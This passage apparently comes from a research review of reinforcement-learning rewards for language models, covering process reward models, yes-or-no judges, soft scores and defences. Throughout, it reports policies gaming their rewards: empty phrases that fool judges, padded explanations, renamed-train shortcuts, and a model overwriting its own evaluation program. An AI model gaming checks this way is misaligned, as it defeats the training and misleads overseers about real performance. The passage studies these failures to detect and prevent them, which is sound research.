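The proposition's condition may not have held throughout the run with λ = 0.01. In a healthy 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 17% of commands were invalid. At that rate, the standard deviation of the penalties is 0.038, while that of the extra reward cannot exceed 0.01, so the extra reward would have dominated only in groups with few invalid commands. Wang acknowledges that the three runs cannot separate the effects of the penalty and the extra reward. But the runs without the extra reward had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone did not cause the collapse.

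### What the agents came to do

The collapse occurred at every model size. Success reached exactly zero at step 30 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, step 85 for 4 billion and step 65 for 8 billion. The collapse also occurred with groups of 8 and 16 attempts.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy and compared it with a healthy one. The collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and 93% of its commands repeated the previous command, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its commands were invalid. It predicted its next observation perfectly, but it used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

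The collapse reinforces itself because, as the policy moves towards predictable behaviour, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the extra reward determines more of the updates. In the runs where Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100%, at which point the task reward no longer produced any update. Removing the division by the standard deviation after the collapse left success at zero for another 50 steps. Gradually reducing λ to zero worked only when the reduction finished before performance began to fall.

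### Which ways of using the predictions worked

Wang then kept the prediction task but changed how it was used in training. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 test games, with the same random seed in every row.

| Use of the predictions | Division by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 42.9% |
| Extra reward | Yes | 0.7% |
| Extra reward, all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
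| Extra reward, normalised separately and capped | Yes | 27.9% |
| Extra reward | No | 52.9% |
| None | No | 57.9% |
| Separate loss, correct predictions | Yes | 68.6% |
| Separate loss, shuffled predictions | Yes | 81.4% |
| Separate loss, random words | Yes | 87.1% |

Either removing the division or dropping the all-fail groups was enough to prevent the collapse, but the extra reward still brought no measurable benefit. Without the division, the policy did 5 points better when it received no extra reward, a difference well within chance for 140 games.

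The methods in the last three rows leave the reward unchanged and train the policy directly to write a given text, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training on correct predictions beat the matching baseline with all three random seeds. Training on shuffled predictions or random words did at least as well, so the benefit did not come from learning to predict the environment. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on correct predictions fell to zero success, while the third reached 85.0%.

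The variant that dropped all-fail groups and the two that did not divide by the group's standard deviation had only one run each, and all the variants used one family of models. The evidence that the division causes the collapse is broader. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the extra reward lowered success from 60.0% to 0.5% with the division and left it at 57.5% without. On ALFWorld, PPO and RLOO, which do not use this division, did not collapse with the same extra reward, but a variant of GRPO that forms its groups differently and keeps the division did collapse.

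### Process reward models as the whole reward

In mathematics, step scores usually come from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two such models as the only reward for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, which it almost never solves, so every attempt failed in nearly every group.

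The first scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is trained to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score in the solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy's entire output had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error for the scorer to penalise. In a separate test on finished solutions, deleting the question lowered this model's scores by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that its scores depend little on whether a solution addresses the problem.

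The second scorer, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a partial solution will succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. When Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest may not reflect better mathematics either, because so few answers were right.

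*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse with Qwen2.5-7B. Around iteration 30, a policy trained only on a process reward model's scores began to write empty or extremely short answers.

### Consulting the scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, used the same Qwen scorer but trained on easier problems, from the MATH dataset. In one run they replaced the correctness reward with the product of all the step scores. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 31.16% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 71.11% for a policy trained on correctness. (These are two separately trained policies, not one policy before and after.)

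To fix this, they use the step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, they use only the correctness reward, as in standard GRPO. If every answer is right, they make no update.

VeriGate, the full method, also gives each step its own advantage. It adds up the scores from step j to the end of solution i,

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the number of steps. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step therefore gets credit for the steps that follow it.

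| Reward for the 1.5B policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores, all groups | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, gated | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Sums of step scores, all groups | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Sums of step scores, gated (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate alone restores nearly all the lost accuracy, even with the product reward. The improvement over plain GRPO is smaller, with VeriGate raising average accuracy across six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8%. More than two thirds of that gain comes from AMC, a set of competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average rises from 42.0% to 43.6%. The product reward does little harm at that size, where accuracy on GSM8K is 92.0%, compared with 92.3% with the correctness reward. Agrawal and colleagues trained the larger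 model by adjusting only small added matrices, which may have limited how much training could change it.

They also trained on 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model had failed on every attempt. Correctness stayed close to zero with every method, including VeriGate, even though process scores rose quickly under the product reward. After training, 1.7% of answers were right under the product reward and 1.6% under VeriGate. The product-reward policy's answers scored 0.51 with the training scorer but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, a different process reward model. VeriGate's scored 0.20 and 0.14. The product reward had therefore taught the policy to tailor its answers to the training scorer, while VeriGate's benefit on these problems appears only in its higher Math-Shepherd score, which also comes from a learned model.

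Training on these hard problems still affected performance elsewhere. GSM8K accuracy was 49.4% with the correctness reward, 64.5% with the product reward and 68.0% with VeriGate. Scoring failed attempts worked better here than leaving them unscored, even with the product reward, which did serious damage on the full dataset. The comparison leaves out the model before training, so the higher figures could be improvements or smaller losses.

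### Why scoring failures helps in one design and harms in another

The gate cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang's reward was almost gated already. In a group with both successes and failures, the success reward of 10 determines the standard deviation, so the prediction reward has little influence. As in VeriGate, the graded score matters mainly when every attempt has failed.

Normalisation does not make VeriGate safe either. Agrawal and colleagues prove that its advantages stay the same if all the summed scores for a prompt are shifted or scaled together, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. GRPO's ordinary formula has the same property, which is what cancelled Wang's coefficient. This property blocks a trick that raises every answer's score equally, but if only some of the answers use a trick, they still get a full-sized advantage.

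The effect of step-by-step scores depends largely on whether the policy can raise them without getting closer to a solution. Wang's agent could predict perfectly by repeating one command, and Tiwari and colleagues' policy could avoid every error by writing no mathematics. When Wang tried random extra rewards with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise was harmful, but the complete collapse required a score that the policy could learn to raise.

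VeriGate's score also has a weakness of this kind. Suppose two wrong solutions have two and five steps, and every step scores 0.8. The longer solution's first step gets an advantage of +1.74 and the shorter one's gets −0.41, only because more scores follow it in the longer solution. *DeepSeekMath* normalised the step scores before adding them, so equal scores would have produced no update.

The correctness reward probably limits this weakness. The smaller policy found no right answer to 45.6% of the MATH prompts before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On most of the other prompts, padding or an empty answer would score lower than a correct solution. Wang's agents lost this correction as they stopped succeeding, and the policy trained on AIME problems never had it. A gate therefore offers less protection when nearly all the training problems are too hard. Gupta and Joshi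 also cite evidence that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as training changes the policy's answers.

The share of tests that a program passes is harder to raise without real progress, though a policy can still raise it by writing code that handles only the easy cases. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a policy that never fully solved a family of programming tasks first trained on this share. Fewer than 1% of its programs then passed every test, but that was enough for it to learn from a binary reward, and its success rate rose suddenly. Progress soon levelled off when the policy trained on the share alone. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that rewarding this share led to faster early learning than a binary reward, but no higher final performance.

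The size of the update determines how much a flawed score can affect training. Wang's agents were safe when training only subtracted the mean, and HERO's narrow bands work similarly. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the direction of the update by subtracting the group's average or a minimum score for a correct answer, whichever is higher. If every answer in a group scores below the minimum, training discourages all of them, as it would with Nie and colleagues' fixed reference point. A policy trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than one trained with GRPO, and one trained on mathematics did better on coding.

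Even a score designed to measure progress can fail. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes, a task it had never solved. They rewarded each step by how much it changed a second model's chance of finishing the path. If the second model never succeeded, every score was zero. Second models that solved 65% or 85% of the graphs gave nonzero scores to at least half of the steps, but the policy still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters. The policy learned the task with only a correctness reward when the training data also included graphs with five branches of five nodes. The easier graphs had to require the same search. When they had only two branches, the policy learned to explore two and stop, and when their paths had only two nodes,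 it learned to look up the answer directly.

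## How policies exploit yes-or-no judges and graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict gives no credit for partial progress, and policies can still exploit it, sometimes by giving empty answers. If the reward is instead the judge's probability of a yes, it can reinforce a trick that the judge would have rejected when the policy cannot solve the prompt. But when the policy sometimes solves the prompt, this soft score can favour a right answer over a trick that a verdict would have rewarded equally.

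### Random errors

A verifier can make many errors without teaching bad habits, as long as the errors do not depend on what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv and colleagues, 2025), which flipped every reward for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to them earned 1 and right answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Both error rates were 40%, so Youden's index J was 0.2, and right answers still earned more on average. (The training algorithm was PPO.)

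This tolerance has limits. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), also cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that flipping the rewards of whole groups did less harm than flipping those of individual rollouts. The best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run with up to 15% of groups flipped, but flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

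The KL penalty also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues extended Mroueh's formula for the success rate after each round to noisy verdicts:

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−J/(β√(F(1 − F) + ε))))

Here F = FPR + J · pₙ₋₁ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and both error rates are 40%. How much these random errors lower the final success rate depends on β. With β = 1, the success rate settles at about 14%, compared with 45% without errors. With β = 0.1, it settles at about 86%, compared with almost 100%.

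### Collapse under yes-or-no verdicts

Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the reward. The judge could see the reference answers. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the outputs were the same short phrase announcing that reasoning would follow, with no reasoning after it. The judge marked about 90% of the outputs correct.

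The judge agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). But when Zhao and colleagues gave it ten content-free replies, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases, it accepted them 67% of the time on average across five benchmarks. Ordinary answers seldom look like this, so testing the judge on them does not reveal the flaw.

Su and colleagues used the same 72-billion-parameter model as judge and evaluator in their comparison of verdicts with probabilities. On their exam questions, the model accepted 51% of the content-free replies, while the 7-billion-parameter verifier they distilled from it accepted only 0.1%. A policy that had collapsed into giving only such replies would probably have scored around 50% with their evaluator. They reported scores of 25% to 31%, so a complete collapse of this kind is unlikely in those runs. This is only a rough check,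 because the prompts given to the judge differed.

The run with the empty phrases used REINFORCE with four answers per question. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found the same problem under GRPO, using Qwen3-30B as a yes-or-no judge and ten random seeds per experiment. Training collapsed in five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi report that most of the collapsed policies on MATH settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

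If half of all seeds lead to collapse, a single run has an even chance of showing no problem. Most comparisons of yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities have used one run per setting, so a good result for either reward is weak evidence that policies cannot exploit it.

Training a model specifically to check answers does not reliably prevent exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-Based Verifiers* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), a policy learned to exploit a verifier fine-tuned for mathematics, and the training reward diverged from the true reward near step 450. A discriminative verifier, which only classifies answers as right or wrong, remained safe from exploitation in the same study.

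A policy can trick even a deterministic checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find logical rules from examples. In one kind of problem, the model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the listed trains. The policy learned to list the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but gives no way to classify any other train. According to Gupta and Joshi, training reward and true reward began to diverge around step 250.

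### Which flaws a policy finds

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues planted false positives in the checkers for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results. The policy ended with 0.6% of its answers right when the checker accepted any answer that mentioned a certain programming language, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when a polite opening word triggered the false positive, and the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

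A trick that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, so a policy gains from it only where ordinary attempts earn less. Egashira and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much more reward it earned by using it. Policies can also learn to avoid a checker's false negatives. One policy trained with a checker that rejected answers in English began answering in Chinese.

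Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested a similar idea on flaws that real judges already had. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of accepted responses with that pattern in one training step:

exposure = N · p̂ · FPR

N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of responses in which the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. If there are 256 responses per step, the policy produces the pattern in 4% of them, and the judge accepts it on 60% of problems, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6.1.

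Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including empty symbols, random characters, claims that the answer is correct and instructions addressed to the judge. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced them on its own; only 19 of its 174,760 initial responses matched any of the patterns. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of supervised fine-tuning at different rates, measured each pattern's exposure, and trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps.

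Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in six of the 12, and predictions based on the policy's initial rate alone in two. Six further runs used only two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the separate rates gave different predictions. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

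Huang and colleagues' verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was fine-tuned from, 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted empty symbols on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

Exposure predicts which exploit the policy learns first, but not which one it ends up with. GRPO compares each response with its group, so once most responses in the group contain the same exploit, another can gain on it only if the judge accepts it more often. An exploit with low initial exposure can take over later in this way.

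The same comparison explains why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, policies exploited the judge on the hard prompts but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A trick that the judge accepts 61% of the time gains nothing on average if the judge accepts 64% of all responses.

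These experiments cover one small policy and a known list of patterns that the researchers had taught it beforehand. The three control runs without this training showed no exploitation. The formula is therefore best for ranking known flaws, and it cannot be used to predict exploits that nobody has thought to measure.

Some false positives never lead to a general exploit because each works on only one prompt. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, accepted some wrong programs. Another set of runs used about a hundred different tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower than in the other runs, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

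The share of wrongly rewarded programs started at its long-run level and did not grow over the 400 steps. Zhang found the same errors in the model before training. In the largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that passes weak tests for one task seldom helps with another, so no single trick could spread. An empty phrase that fools a judge, by contrast, can work on thousands of questions.

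### What a soft score changes

Suppose a judge gives an ordinary wrong answer a 0.002 probability of being correct and an empty trick a probability of 0.27. It rejects both, so counting false positives reveals no weakness. But a policy trained on the probabilities can learn to produce the trick instead of the ordinary wrong answer.

The table compares the two rewards in three groups of four answers. A threshold of 0.5 turns each probability into a binary reward, and the two right-hand columns show the advantages after dividing by the standard deviation.

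| Group | Answer | Probability | Threshold | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Empty trick | 0.30 | 0 | +1.73 |
| All wrong | Three other answers | 0.02 each | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Right answer and weak trick | Right | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.65 |
| Right answer and weak trick | Empty trick | 0.30 | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| Right answer and weak trick | Two other answers | 0.02 each | −0.58 each | −0.80 each |
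| Right answer and strong trick | Right | 0.95 | +1 | +1.39 |
| Right answer and strong trick | Empty trick | 0.60 | +1 | +0.51 |
| Right answer and strong trick | Two other answers | 0.02 each | −1 each | −0.95 each |

In the all-wrong group, the threshold produces no update, but the soft score gives the trick the largest advantage possible in a group of four. That advantage would be the same if the trick scored only 0.05.

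Sampled verdicts fall between the two. If the judge said yes to the trick with probability 0.30 and to each of the other answers with probability 0.02, the trick's expected advantage would be about +0.48. With soft scores that are mean-centred but not divided by their standard deviation, it would be +0.21, a third of the +0.63 that the right answer would get in the second group.

In the second group, which includes one right answer, the soft score no longer reinforces the weak trick and gives it a slightly negative advantage. The threshold gives all rejected answers the same score, so the trick's advantage is lower, at −0.58. This makes the threshold the safer reward here.

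Soft scores do better in the third group, where the trick has crossed the threshold. Binary reward reinforces the trick as strongly as the right answer, but the soft score gives it little more than a third of the right answer's advantage. If three answers used the trick and the fourth was right, binary reward would give all four a 1 and produce no update. The soft score would give the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each trick −0.58, which could reduce the policy's use of the trick.

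This protection depends on the judge giving right answers a higher probability than tricks. If it gave the three tricks 0.99 and the right answer 0.95, the signs would reverse, with the right answer getting an advantage of −1.73 and each trick +0.58. The threshold would still produce no update. This case is realistic because Qi and colleagues found that judges can be more confident in incorrect verdicts than in correct ones.

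Soft scores may also help a policy improve a trick gradually. Suppose that four versions of an empty answer score 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35. None passes the threshold, but under GRPO the best gets an advantage of +1.45. Repeated updates could move the policy towards higher-scoring versions until the judge accepts them. With a threshold, the policy would have to produce an acceptable version by chance before training could reinforce it.

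The exposure calculation must change for the same reason. A pattern that always scores 0.30 has zero exposure under a threshold, because the judge never accepts it. Under a soft reward, exposure depends on how the pattern's average score compares with the scores of the other answers in the group, even if the difference is small. An audit before training should therefore record probabilities as well as false positives.

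How much this matters depends on the judge. If it gives a trick a 0.99 probability of being correct, thresholding changes nothing in an all-wrong group. Soft scores add the most risk on prompts that the policy never solves. Policies can exploit yes-or-no verdicts on easier prompts, such as those in Lyu and colleagues' hard set, each of which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts.

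### Training with a known true reward

Graded scores share at least some weaknesses with yes-or-no verdicts. Li and colleagues took short strings that made a small yes-or-no judge accept wrong answers and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses scoring at least 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9% in a set that should have scored poorly. The test used fixed responses, so it does not show how quickly a policy would find such a string during training.

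In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tracked exploitation during training using an exact measure of the true reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program considered ten features of each request, such as the user's role and the type of data. By testing combinations of features, the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determined each decision.

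The true score rewarded an explanation for naming the features that mattered and leaving out the others, and deducted points for excessive length or the wrong decision. One flawed reward measured only how far the named features sufficed to determine the decision. Another measured the share of decisive features that the explanation named. Both were graded, and neither penalized naming irrelevant features. A binary reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision.

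Before reinforcement learning, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows results after 150 steps of training with group-relative advantages. Paired values come from two seeds.

| Reward | Scale | True score | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Graded | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Named features are sufficient | Graded | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Share of decisive features named | Graded | 0.692 | 75 |
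| Decision is right | Binary | 0.714 | 137 |
| Language model identifies the named features | Graded | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy exploited the two flawed graded rewards by naming extra features. In one run with the sufficiency reward, that reward reached 0.940 on held-out requests while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three determined the decision.

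The binary reward reached its maximum almost immediately, because the model already stated the right decision. The rewards within a group were then usually identical, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no update. The true score changed little, and training with the binary reward missed the improvement available from the exact score.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested how well each reward ranked explanations before training. When two explanations had different true scores, the sufficiency reward preferred the worse one 21% of the time and the binary check 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The sufficiency reward still did more damage in these runs because it kept producing updates. In a later replication with different software, however, one run with the binary reward lost 0.094 relative to the exact reward, about as much as the matching run with the sufficiency reward, so a lack of updates does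 not guarantee that the policy will stay unchanged.

The comparison leaves the effect of grading uncertain because the binary reward checked something different from the two graded ones. If Arunkumar and colleagues had applied a threshold to the sufficiency score, a list of every feature would still have passed. The language-model reward also suggests that graded scores are not all equally exploitable, since training on it produced a true score close to that from the exact reward, although in only one run.

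A researcher could isolate the effect of grading by training some policies on one judge's probabilities and others on thresholded versions of them, while checking every rollout independently. Su and colleagues kept the judge fixed, but also took the test grades from that model or its teacher. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a separate evaluator when they compared true-or-false marks with ratings, but combined several marks into a graded total in both conditions. Neither comparison can show whether thresholding prevented a policy from learning a trick.

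### Defences tested during training

The most direct defence is to retrain the judge on the tricks that fool it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were right answers in untidy formats, and the other half included realistic wrong answers and strings that had fooled judges. None of the 20 GRPO runs with the retrained judge collapsed, while eight of 20 did with the original. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives in training, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 655 to 42.

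Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues searched again after retraining and still found new strings that the judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment also counted accepted answers, which can miss a problem with soft scores. If a judge lowers a trick's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, it now rejects the trick, but a soft score could still reinforce it when every other answer scores lower.

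Testing a verifier on a fixed list of strings can also give false reassurance. In such a test by Li and colleagues, a model called General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of wrong answers, but they still observed reward hacking when they used it in training. Zhao and colleagues' list included a reply of one blank space, which the same verifier accepted on 67% of MATH problems.

Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler form of retraining. They took 20,000 model responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences wrong and added them to the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used for their distilled verifier. The new judge accepted almost none of the content-free replies and agreed with human graders about as often as before. They did not train a policy against it.

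Blocking one exploit by rule may only lead the policy to use another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs while automatically rejecting one pattern, and the policy exploited a different pattern in all four. In two cases, the blocked pattern had been the first exploited in the original run, and blocking it delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other. Before training, they correctly predicted the new first exploit in three of the four runs.

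Testing for the property that the trick lacks can work better. Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and their cars before testing the model's rule, so a real rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails. When they used this check as the training reward, the gap between scores from the original checker and the stricter one stayed near zero. The method works only for tasks where researchers can change irrelevant details without changing what counts as a right answer.

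Some systems combine a language model with exact checks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers on records of 450 finished attempts by agents to complete tasks in simulated phone apps. A language-model judge alone had a precision of 0.53, meaning that 53% of the attempts it accepted were right. A verifier that used exact checks for items such as identifiers, and a language model only for flexible text, had a precision of 0.99.

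Occasional access to a reliable verifier helps less than one might expect. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with an accurate one on some training steps. Using the accurate checker every ten steps was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Gupta and Joshi report that even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

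Statistical correction addresses a different problem. In its simplest form, it replaces the binary reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

so that right answers average 1 and wrong answers 0 when errors are random. El Mansouri and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming with a correction of this type. They had to apply it after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

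But suppose the verifier has average error rates of 10% in both directions and always accepts a particular trick. The correction raises the reward for accepted answers from 1 to 1.125 and lowers it for rejected answers from 0 to −0.125. The trick still earns as much as an accepted right answer, and the gap between its reward and a rejected answer's grows from 1 to 1.25. Average error rates don't show which wrong answers the policy can learn to produce.

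Researchers can also use the policy's activations to reduce hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, Wu and Tang trained a model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code. They identified a direction in the model's activations associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantages of rollouts that scored highly on it. Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of rollouts, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method required access to the model's activations and covered only one exploit.

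Testing whether any of these defences works requires independent evaluation, but another judge may share the flaw. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that policies trained with judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the stronger judge used to measure quality. One policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark in this way. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.
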